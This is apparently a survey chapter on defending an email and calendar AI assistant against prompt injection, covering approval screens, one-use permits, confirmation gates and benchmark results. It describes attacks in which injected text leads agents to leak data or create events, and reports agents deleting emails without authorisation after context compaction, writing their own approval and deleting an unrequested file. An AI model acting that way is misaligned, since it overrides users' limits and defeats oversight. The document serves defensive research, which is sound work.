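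Under the least demanding arrangement, the checker asks Maya only when the rules don't give a clear answer. It would send the public summary to Ben without asking, refuse to send the full report to the stranger, and ask her about the new supplier. Microsoft argued for this approach in a response to a US government consultation, saying that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

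### What the screen must show

A prompt that only asks "Send message to Ben?" hides most of what matters. Before Maya can give meaningful consent, the screen has to show her:

- the full address of every recipient, including those in "cc" and "bcc", and the members of any mailing list
- the whole body of the message
- every attachment, with a way to open it
- for an event, the time, the description, the guests and everyone else who can read the details

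The checker should take this information from the call itself and from its own lookups, never from the assistant's summary.

Even an accurate list of these details may not be enough for the user to spot a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Injected text gets the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user would have to know how the agent made the file to see what was wrong.

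The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
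| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. The volunteer still had to decide whether the result broke the restriction.

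Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from the combined statement may be due to chance. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Volunteers did equally badly with both screens when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 such requests.

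Maya's screen should therefore also quote her original request and warn her if an attachment contains material from the confidential report. The information-flow labels described earlier could supply that warning if they are correct. The volunteers always saw accurate statements, but when Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a screen that relied on it couldn't warn the user about the rest.

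### Approval for one exact call

Maya's approval must also apply only to what she saw. If the checker recorded only that she had approved "a message to Ben", the assistant could replace the summary with the full report after she clicked.

Agenra prevents this with a one-use permit. Trusted code creates the permit when the reviewer approves a call, and the agent can't create one itself. The permit records the operation, the actual value of every argument, and an identifier for each stored value the call uses. Shivakumar and colleagues describe what happens when the agent makes the call:

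1. The checker looks for an unused permit that matches the call exactly, and refuses the call if there isn't one.
2. It applies all its other rules. If any of them blocks the call, the permit remains unused.
3. If the call passes, the checker marks the permit as used and only then contacts the mail server.

If the recipient or the body changes, the permit no longer authorizes the call. If the send fails, the permit still counts as used, so Maya has to approve another attempt, and that attempt must also fit within the send quota.

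The match is stricter than a text comparison. If the assistant later produces an identical summary, the new copy gets a new identifier and needs a new approval. Maya may have to answer an extra question, but approval never depends on assuming that two identical texts came from the same source.

A permit also doesn't override the other rules. In Agenra's example policy, only public data may leave by email, so the checker blocks the raw report even after a reviewer has approved that exact call. This means Maya can't accidentally override the confidentiality rule by clicking to approve. If she wants Ben to have a confidential figure, she needs a trusted release.

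The permit can't show whether Maya read the screen carefully. It also covers only the values in the call, and the call's effect may depend on other things. For example, someone could add a contractor to a mailing list after Maya approves a message to it, or her company could change who can read her calendar. The checker should look up the recipients and readers again just before the call runs, and ask her again if they have changed.

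### A record of consent and a claim of consent

The stranger could claim in the email that Maya has already agreed to send the report. The assistant might accept this, so the checker must look for a record that only the approval system can write.

Yin tested this difference with 30 malicious scenarios, 20 legitimate ones and 12 kinds of attack. One defence, a confirmation gate, blocked high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation. It ignored any text claiming that the user had agreed. Another defence checked only whether the action's arguments were acceptable, for instance whether the recipient was on an approved list. In the adaptive tests, the attacker rewrote the attack after each refusal.

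| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks, three rounds | Adaptive attacks, seven rounds | Legitimate scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Argument check | 6.7% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |

Without a defence, 33.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded. The confirmation gate didn't make the model harder to mislead. By the seventh round, the model was proposing a high-risk action in 83.3% of cases, and the gate blocked the action every time.

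This zero follows largely from the design, since the attacks couldn't write to the confirmation record. The test shows that the gate worked as intended and didn't stop legitimate actions. The test assumes an honest record of consent, so it can't measure how often a real user would confirm the wrong action. Yin's paper is also a single-author preprint, Yin built the small testbed, and most runs used one model. The AgentDojo results reported earlier don't confirm this result, because the gate in those tests used a list of approved recipients instead of recorded consent.

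Yin cites two other results that show why a reliable record of the user's confirmation matters. One system used a language model to judge whether a passage looked like a user's confirmation. In its permissive mode 98.4% of attacks succeeded, and its strict mode blocked every legitimate action. A second system checked confirmations that the platform had recorded and stopped every attack, but when 10% of the confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The flaw in Claude for Chrome described earlier, which let another extension fake a user's click, suggests how an attacker might create a false record.

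### When the instruction to wait is lost

Maya could tell the assistant not to send anything until she has seen it, but that instruction can be lost during a long task because it is part of the model's context. When the context nears the model's limit, many systems replace the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to such instructions when an agent's context is compacted. They based their experiment on a reported incident from February 2026, in which the open-source assistant OpenClaw deleted a user's emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The researchers gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, but not to act until told. They let the agent work until its context was compacted, then told it to continue, but never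 authorised a deletion. They did this 20 times and continued each run separately with five different phrases, such as "keep going", for 100 sessions in total.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left out the instruction to wait, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it.

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

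Wang and colleagues also built a tool that stores lasting instructions separately and adds them back after compaction. In their wider tests, it preserved more than 90% of instructions, and the model followed them 93% to 96% of the time. This is a clear improvement, but compliance still depends on the model. The inbox agent's delete tool had no approval gate. A gate that required a recorded approval would have blocked all of these deletions, whatever the summary contained.

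The experiment tested only deletions by one model, so the percentages may not apply to sending mail. But an instruction like "show me every message before you send it" can disappear from a summary in the same way. The rule should be in the checker, where compaction can't remove it.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. By default, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless.

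Stronger evidence comes from a controlled test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing approval requests with the classifier. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects, and the test used shell commands, which are harder to read than an email to a colleague.

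*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied more familiar tasks in a simulation. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a day of emails, bookings and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

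Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. In a second group, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participants. It referred all seven extra actions, and the participants approved 46.1% of them. A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the extra actions they were asked about.

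Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88.2% of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many real users would welcome. But the same group approved reading private messages 35.3% of the time, although nobody had asked for it. The third group's rate may be high partly because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked about those actions. Yan didn't include any attacks, and the participants had nothing of their own at stake.

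Constant requests can also lead people to turn off approval entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions automatically, and in 31, the approval requests showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

To make the best use of Maya's attention, her assistant should ask rarely, and only about actions that the other rules can't settle. Combining questions may also help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people examine a plan more closely than a single step. Maya's assistant could show her the message to Ben and the Thursday event on one screen and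 ask once, with a separate permit for each call.

### Misleading drafts

A careful user can still approve a harmful draft if it looks like the result she wanted. The assistant might put an address that resembles Ben's in the "to" field and tell Maya that the message is ready for Ben. Zhu and Wang's gateway, described earlier, accepted some unsafe drafts of this general kind.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) measured how often people notice that an agent is working against them. The 303 participants completed realistic tasks, such as managing a mailbox or choosing a job candidate, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Technical experts were more susceptible in some scenarios, which the paper attributes partly to the experts' trust in the agent's process. Not all participants were looking at an approval screen,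 so these figures don't predict how many would approve a misleading email.

The study also found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, because people took them as a sign of openness. Warnings worked better when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. A note at the bottom of every draft telling Maya to review it would probably achieve little. If a warning says she has never written to this address and shows the one she normally uses for Ben, she can compare the two.

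### When current assistants ask

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browser agent launched in early 2025, said that Operator asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. OpenAI's current products may follow different rules. Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions to Gemini after researchers attacked it through calendar invitations.

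Anthropic is moving away from asking users to approve each action. On October 22, 2026, it announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. The review lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, while Claude looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic didn't specify in the announcement whether sending an email or inviting a guest counts as risky. In Claude Code, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do that, users have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

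This approach avoids much of the approval fatigue, but it replaces the user's judgement with a model's. The classifier in Anthropic's test missed 11% of the dangerous commands. For Maya's mail, a fixed rule on recipients and confidential data should therefore apply before any such classifier, so that the report can't go to the stranger if the classifier makes a mistake.

### Agents that work unattended

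If Maya's assistant works overnight, she can't answer its questions. The checker shouldn't treat her silence as consent. It can save the message as a draft and let the assistant continue with work that doesn't depend on the message. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, so an unattended task may stop until someone comes back.

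Maya could approve some messages before she leaves, but an exact-call permit works only for a message that already exists. She can't give one for a summary the assistant will write at 3 a.m. A recurring job needs fixed rules instead, such as those in Silverlock's template for a nightly summary.

If the assistant saves every draft for the morning, Maya might find 50 of them and approve them without reading. The assistant should group routine drafts together and list drafts with new recipients or confidential attachments first. It should also discard outdated requests, such as an invitation to a meeting that has already passed.

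## What tests of the combined controls show

Maya's assistant would need several of these controls at once, because each allows something another would block. Researchers have tested several combinations on AgentDojo. All stopped most attacks, but they differed widely in how many legitimate tasks the agent could still complete.

### AgentCap and Progent on the same attacks

AgentCap issues a token for a call only if the call passes checks on the purpose the agent gives, the source of protected arguments such as the recipient, any steps that must come first, and whether the agent already holds a permission that it mustn't combine with the new one. Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo setting from the tool descriptions and user tasks, and didn't change the policies after testing began. They ran all 97 user tasks and 949 attacked pairs. They also used InjecAgent, a benchmark with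 1,054 attacks that cause direct harm or steal data, and built 51 attack-free cases from its tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Change in utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | −11.7 points |
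| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | −5.9 points |

AgentCap hardly changed utility on AgentDojo during attacks. Utility rose from 73.61% to 74.88% with GPT-4o and fell from 75.68% to 75.04% with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, utility fell by about 12 points with GPT-4o and about 8 points with GPT-5.4.

AgentCap accounts for only part of the zeros with GPT-5.4. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o needed only a text answer, changed an argument the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. A check on tool calls can't stop an attack that needs only a text answer, so GPT-5.4 must have resisted those itself. Suresh and Gao also ran each condition only once, and the 949 pairs reuse a few dozen attacker goals, so a zero is weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests.

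Progent, which has a model write a policy for each request, was tested on the same AgentDojo attacks as AgentCap. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% during one, compared with 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap. Attacks also succeeded less often against AgentCap. Progent's policies often allowed only the argument values that the model had anticipated from the request, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. However, the comparison gave AgentCap an advantage, because people wrote its policies after seeing the kinds of tasks, while a model wrote Progent's from one request at a time.

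Other tests of Progent suggest that its performance depends heavily on who or what writes the policy. According to *NOMOS*, Progent's developers report a 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo with handwritten policies. With generated policies, they report a 1.0% attack success rate and 76.3% utility, compared with 79.4% utility for an undefended agent. *NOMOS* reran the generated version on the banking tasks, using Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, and utility fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account, so the policy couldn't specify the recipient in advance.

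*Bounded Agents* compares its own system with Progent using handwritten policies. No attack succeeded against either system, and their utility differed by less than two percentage points.

### Testing the controls with a compromised model

Most tests measure together whether the model follows the attacker and whether the controls stop it if it does. If the model ignores an attack, the test doesn't show what the controls would have done. *Bounded Agents* tests the controls separately by inserting the benchmark's attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the model had obeyed completely.

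The system's main control is a ban on combinations of actions. An agent may be allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but not to do both in one session. If X is the set of forbidden pairs and type(a) is the kind of action that call a performs, the rule is:

`refuse a if {type(a), t} ∈ X for some action type t already used in the session`

The system also compares each call with the task the user declared, enforces budgets, and requires approval for high-impact actions. The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 609 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. In the workspace setting, the success rate of data theft through `send_email` fell from 90.0% without the controls to 0.0% with them, and no data theft succeeded in the other three settings either. The rate without the controls was below 100% because the inserted call sometimes ran before the agent had read the data it was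 meant to steal.

The controls were much less effective at protecting the calendar. Attacks that created a calendar event in the workspace setting succeeded 97.5% of the time without the controls and 30.0% with them. The checker checks only the type of action, and it classes creating an event as a write, so the attacker's event passes if the user's task also involves a write. Calendar events accounted for 12 of the 18 attacks that succeeded across all four settings.

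The rule against reading and then sending can also be waived if the declared task explicitly includes both actions. If Maya asked her assistant to read a contract and email it to an outside client, she would still need a recipient rule to keep the contract from going to someone else, because the system doesn't check whether the values in each call are safe. The list of forbidden pairs has to be complete. When the researcher removed one pair in a separate test on InjecAgent, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

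The researcher used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to measure how much the controls reduced task completion. Under attack, the model completed 96.2% of the workspace tasks without the controls, 81.5% when the system refused every action that needed approval, and 86.7% when a simulated user approved those actions. Across all four settings, the losses were 13.9 and 8.6 percentage points, respectively. A real user might also approve some harmful actions.

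### Turning a written policy into checks

Many companies already have written rules about payments, customer records or email. *NOMOS* describes a system that converts documents containing such rules into checks. A language model extracts candidate rules from the text several times, and the system keeps those that appear consistently. Ordinary software then repairs or rejects rules that can't work, and a gate applies the resulting rules to every call without using a model.

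Without the repair step, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a shop's customer service could never have worked. For example, the model turned the shop's instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to identify the customer.

A less obvious mistake disabled an email rule meant to block unknown recipients. The rule read a field called `recipient`, but AgentDojo's email tool calls it `recipients`. Yin's gate had the same mismatch. With this and similar mistakes in the workspace rules, attacks succeeded in 7.7% of runs, compared with 7.3% without any rules. The researchers then added a check that compares the fields a rule reads with the fields a tool has. When they replayed the 41 workspace runs in which an attacker's call had gone through, the repaired rules blocked at least one such call in every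 run.

The table shows the results for the final rules with Gemma 4 26B. The researchers wrote a one-page policy for each setting because AgentDojo doesn't supply one.

| Setting | Attack success without the gate | Attack success with the gate | Utility without the gate | Utility with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
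| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel are small enough to be due to chance, but the other two losses aren't. The main rules allow an action only if the user named its target. This works when a user asks to pay a particular person. It fails on many Slack tasks, where the agent has to find a link or channel in someone else's message and use it. Maya's request to reply to whoever wrote about the invoice would fail for the same reason.

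### Reported and executed attacks

An attack success rate can overstate what an attacker achieved. One AgentDojo goal asks the agent to invite a user, Fred, to a Slack workspace, add him to a channel and then remove him from the workspace. The last step undoes the first, so the final state of the workspace wouldn't reveal the attack. The benchmark therefore scores the calls the agent tried to make, and it can record a successful attack even if a checker refused all three.

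Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action and checks the action against logical rules. They report both AgentDojo's normal score and a second score that counts an attack as failed if FORGE refused every call towards the attacker's goal.

They used FORGE to compare two policies on GPT-4o. The first, from FIDES, blocks any call with serious consequences once untrusted text has entered the context. The second, their own, checks whether the user asked for that kind of action and where its destination or target came from. They ran the whole benchmark five times with each policy. Every agent in the table also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

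| Added protection | Utility without an attack | Attack success, normal score | Attack success, corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools | 73.4% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FIDES rule | 33.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

This comparison is better evidence about the two policies than one between separate papers, because the model, attacks and enforcement software were the same. Checking individual arguments nearly doubled utility with no clear loss of security. The reminder also helped. With no reminder or other protection, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time and utility was 79.0%.

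Results also depend heavily on the setup. Suresh and Gao recorded 45.63%, rather than 25.2%, for an unprotected GPT-4o on the same 949 pairs. The two teams probably used different attack texts or agent instructions. A system that reduces the rate to 1% in one paper therefore isn't necessarily better than one that reduces it to 5% in another.

With either of the two FORGE policies in the table, the only attacks that the corrected score still counted as successful came from one AgentDojo travel task. In that task, the attacker wants the agent to recommend a particular hotel, which the agent can do without calling a tool. The benchmark checks only whether the answer contains the hotel's name, so even a warning against the hotel could count as a successful attack. But in three answers that Palumbo and colleagues examined, the agent did recommend the hotel.

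*NOMOS* also reports an executed rate, which counts a recorded attack success only if a malicious call that changes something ran. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the normal attack success rate on the Slack tasks was 10.5%, and the executed rate was zero. All 11 recorded successes came from the attack with Fred, and the gate had refused every call. On the travel tasks, the normal rate was 5.7% and the executed rate was 1.4%, mostly because of the hotel recommendation. On the workspace tasks, the normal rate was 0.4% and the executed rate was zero, because the benchmark's software had counted two conversations that grew too long for the model as successful attacks.

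For Maya, an executed rate better measures whether a checker worked, but it doesn't count harm done through the assistant's answer. EchoLeak sent data out that way, through an image URL. A mail assistant needs a separate test for links and images in its answers.

Both rates can also miss harm caused by tool calls. In eight workspace runs with Llama, the gate blocked every attempt to send stolen data, so the benchmark recorded no successful attack. But the attacker had also told the agent to delete mail, and the agent deleted 37 of the user's existing emails. In another run, with Gemma, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, but the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1, which nobody had asked it to delete. The gate allowed this because the user's request contained the list number "1", which the gate treated as the file's name.

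### Two harmful actions that the rules allowed

The attacks that were still executed in the NOMOS tests all involved travel tasks and came from two kinds of action. In one task, the user asked the agent to send an email, and injected text got it to create a calendar event about booking a hotel room. The written policy allowed an event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some kind of change, so the request to send an email satisfied it.

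A provenance rule on the event's title would have stopped this. Another compiled version of the same policy contained one, and it blocked the same call when the researchers replayed it. A purpose-bound scope would also have worked, since the user hadn't asked for an event. Chance partly determined which version of the rule the compiler produced, so someone has to compare the compiled rules with the written policy before relying on them.

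Calendar events are a weak point in the other systems too. The policy by Palumbo and colleagues requires the user to have asked for an event but doesn't check its title or time, and *Bounded Agents* allowed 30% of the workspace attacks that created events. Maya did ask for an event, so checking only the kind of action wouldn't protect her. Her assistant also needs a limit of one event, a rule on the guests and a check on who can read the details.

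The other action disclosed private data. Llama emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had named in the request, which was also the attacker's. The recipient check passed, and so did the provenance check, because the address had come from the user. *NOMOS* notes that the written policy also allowed the email, since it prohibited sending such details only to addresses the user hadn't named.

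Better enforcement of that policy would not have changed the outcome. The agent needed a rule on which data may go to which recipient, enforced for example by a label showing that only the user may read the passport number. If the user had wanted to send the number, a trusted release could have allowed that one disclosure. An approval screen showing the full message might also have helped, but only if the user noticed the numbers.

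### Whether better models make the controls unnecessary

Every control above blocked some legitimate work, which is hard to justify if the model would have resisted the attack anyway. Models have become much better at resisting attacks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection before releasing it in July 2026. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results from a benchmark that allows the attacker up to 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* identifies the benchmark as a test by the security company Gray Swan.

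| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. When so few attacks succeed, strict controls could do users more harm than good. In the aiAuthZ test, for example, the list of known payees blocked a legitimate payment, even though neither model had completed any attack without the list.

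But results on one test don't reliably predict results on another. OpenAI published its own figures for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna was therefore the most resistant of the three in OpenAI's test, though it was the least resistant in Gray Swan's. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded only about 0.05% of the time against Sol, so a low rate for direct attacks is a poor guide to how safely an agent can read a stranger's email.

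Attack success also depends on how the agent operates. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Repeated attempts matter for email because sending another message costs the attacker almost nothing. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If each of 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success, the combined rate would be:

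`1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38%`

The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios, while others are much easier to attack. Even so, the attacker's success rate was more than six times as high with 15 attempts as with one.

Some of the protection in these products also comes from software around the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5% with the safeguards on. A company that uses the same model in its own mail assistant may not get the lower rate.

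A newer model isn't always safer. Shavit found that GPT-5.2 followed none of 20 injected instructions, whereas a third of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in Suresh and Gao's test without controls. Suresh and Gao had turned off the model's reasoning, which may explain some of the difference, but companies sometimes do the same to save time or money.

Attackers can also adapt to a particular model. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections, then compared it with human testers in scenarios it hadn't trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, and the humans did in 13%. GPT-5.1 is an older model, so the 84% may not apply to current ones. Still, the gap means a model can look safe in human testing and be vulnerable to an automated attacker.

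Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge to hack an AI assistant, in which 6,000 attempts failed. He accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using an agent where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

More persuasive text doesn't help an adaptive attacker against a fixed rule, so the attacker has to find a gap in the rules. In the *NOMOS* banking tests, an adaptive attack got the agent to attempt the attacker's call in 61 of 144 runs, and the gate blocked it every time. In *Bounded Agents*, one of 24 attempts to get round the rules worked, by reading the data in one session and sending it in another. The researcher designed those attacks himself, so an outsider might find more gaps.

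How strict the controls should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Maya could reasonably let a resistant model search her inbox and draft replies with few restrictions. But sending the confidential report to the wrong person can't be undone, so a fixed check on that action is worthwhile even if the model would almost always refuse to do it. This narrow check would also interrupt far less work than a rule that blocks every name the assistant finds by reading.

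### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo covers email and calendars, and it can score whether an agent created an event, but not who could read the event's details on a shared calendar. In the attack on Gemini that Miggo found, the data leaked because the attacker could read a new event. A system could therefore do well on AgentDojo and still allow that attack.

The simulated contacts and payment records are also more reliable than real ones. *NOMOS* points out that AgentDojo's attackers can change text in existing records but can't create new ones. A real attacker could get into the user's payment history by sending a small payment, which would satisfy a rule that trusts everyone in that history. Maya would face the same problem if her mail program saved every sender as a contact.

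The benchmark tests tasks separately, so it also doesn't cover long-running assistants. Maya's assistant, for example, might read a hostile email on Monday, save a note about it, and act on the note on Friday. *Bounded Agents* keeps no record of actions from one session to the next, and Suresh and Gao leave tracking through an agent's lasting memory to future work.

The researchers also knew what kinds of tasks their policies would have to cover. For example, Palumbo and colleagues wrote a rule for requests to delete the largest file, which identifies that file and blocks the deletion of any other. Nobody could write such a rule for every possible request. When the researchers had a model translate an airline's written policy into rules, the translations agreed with a judging model on every decision recorded while they were being built. In new tests, agents using five of these translations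 completed between 67% and 100% of the tasks. The worst translation blocked legitimate cancellations because it included a condition that wasn't in the written policy.

Before a company enforces its rules, it can check whether they would block actions the user wants. *NOMOS* replayed its rules on recorded runs of an unprotected agent to see which calls they would have refused. In a telecoms policy, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed the task. Maya's company could do the same with a few weeks of her assistant's messages and invitations, then check whether she had wanted each action the rules would have refused.
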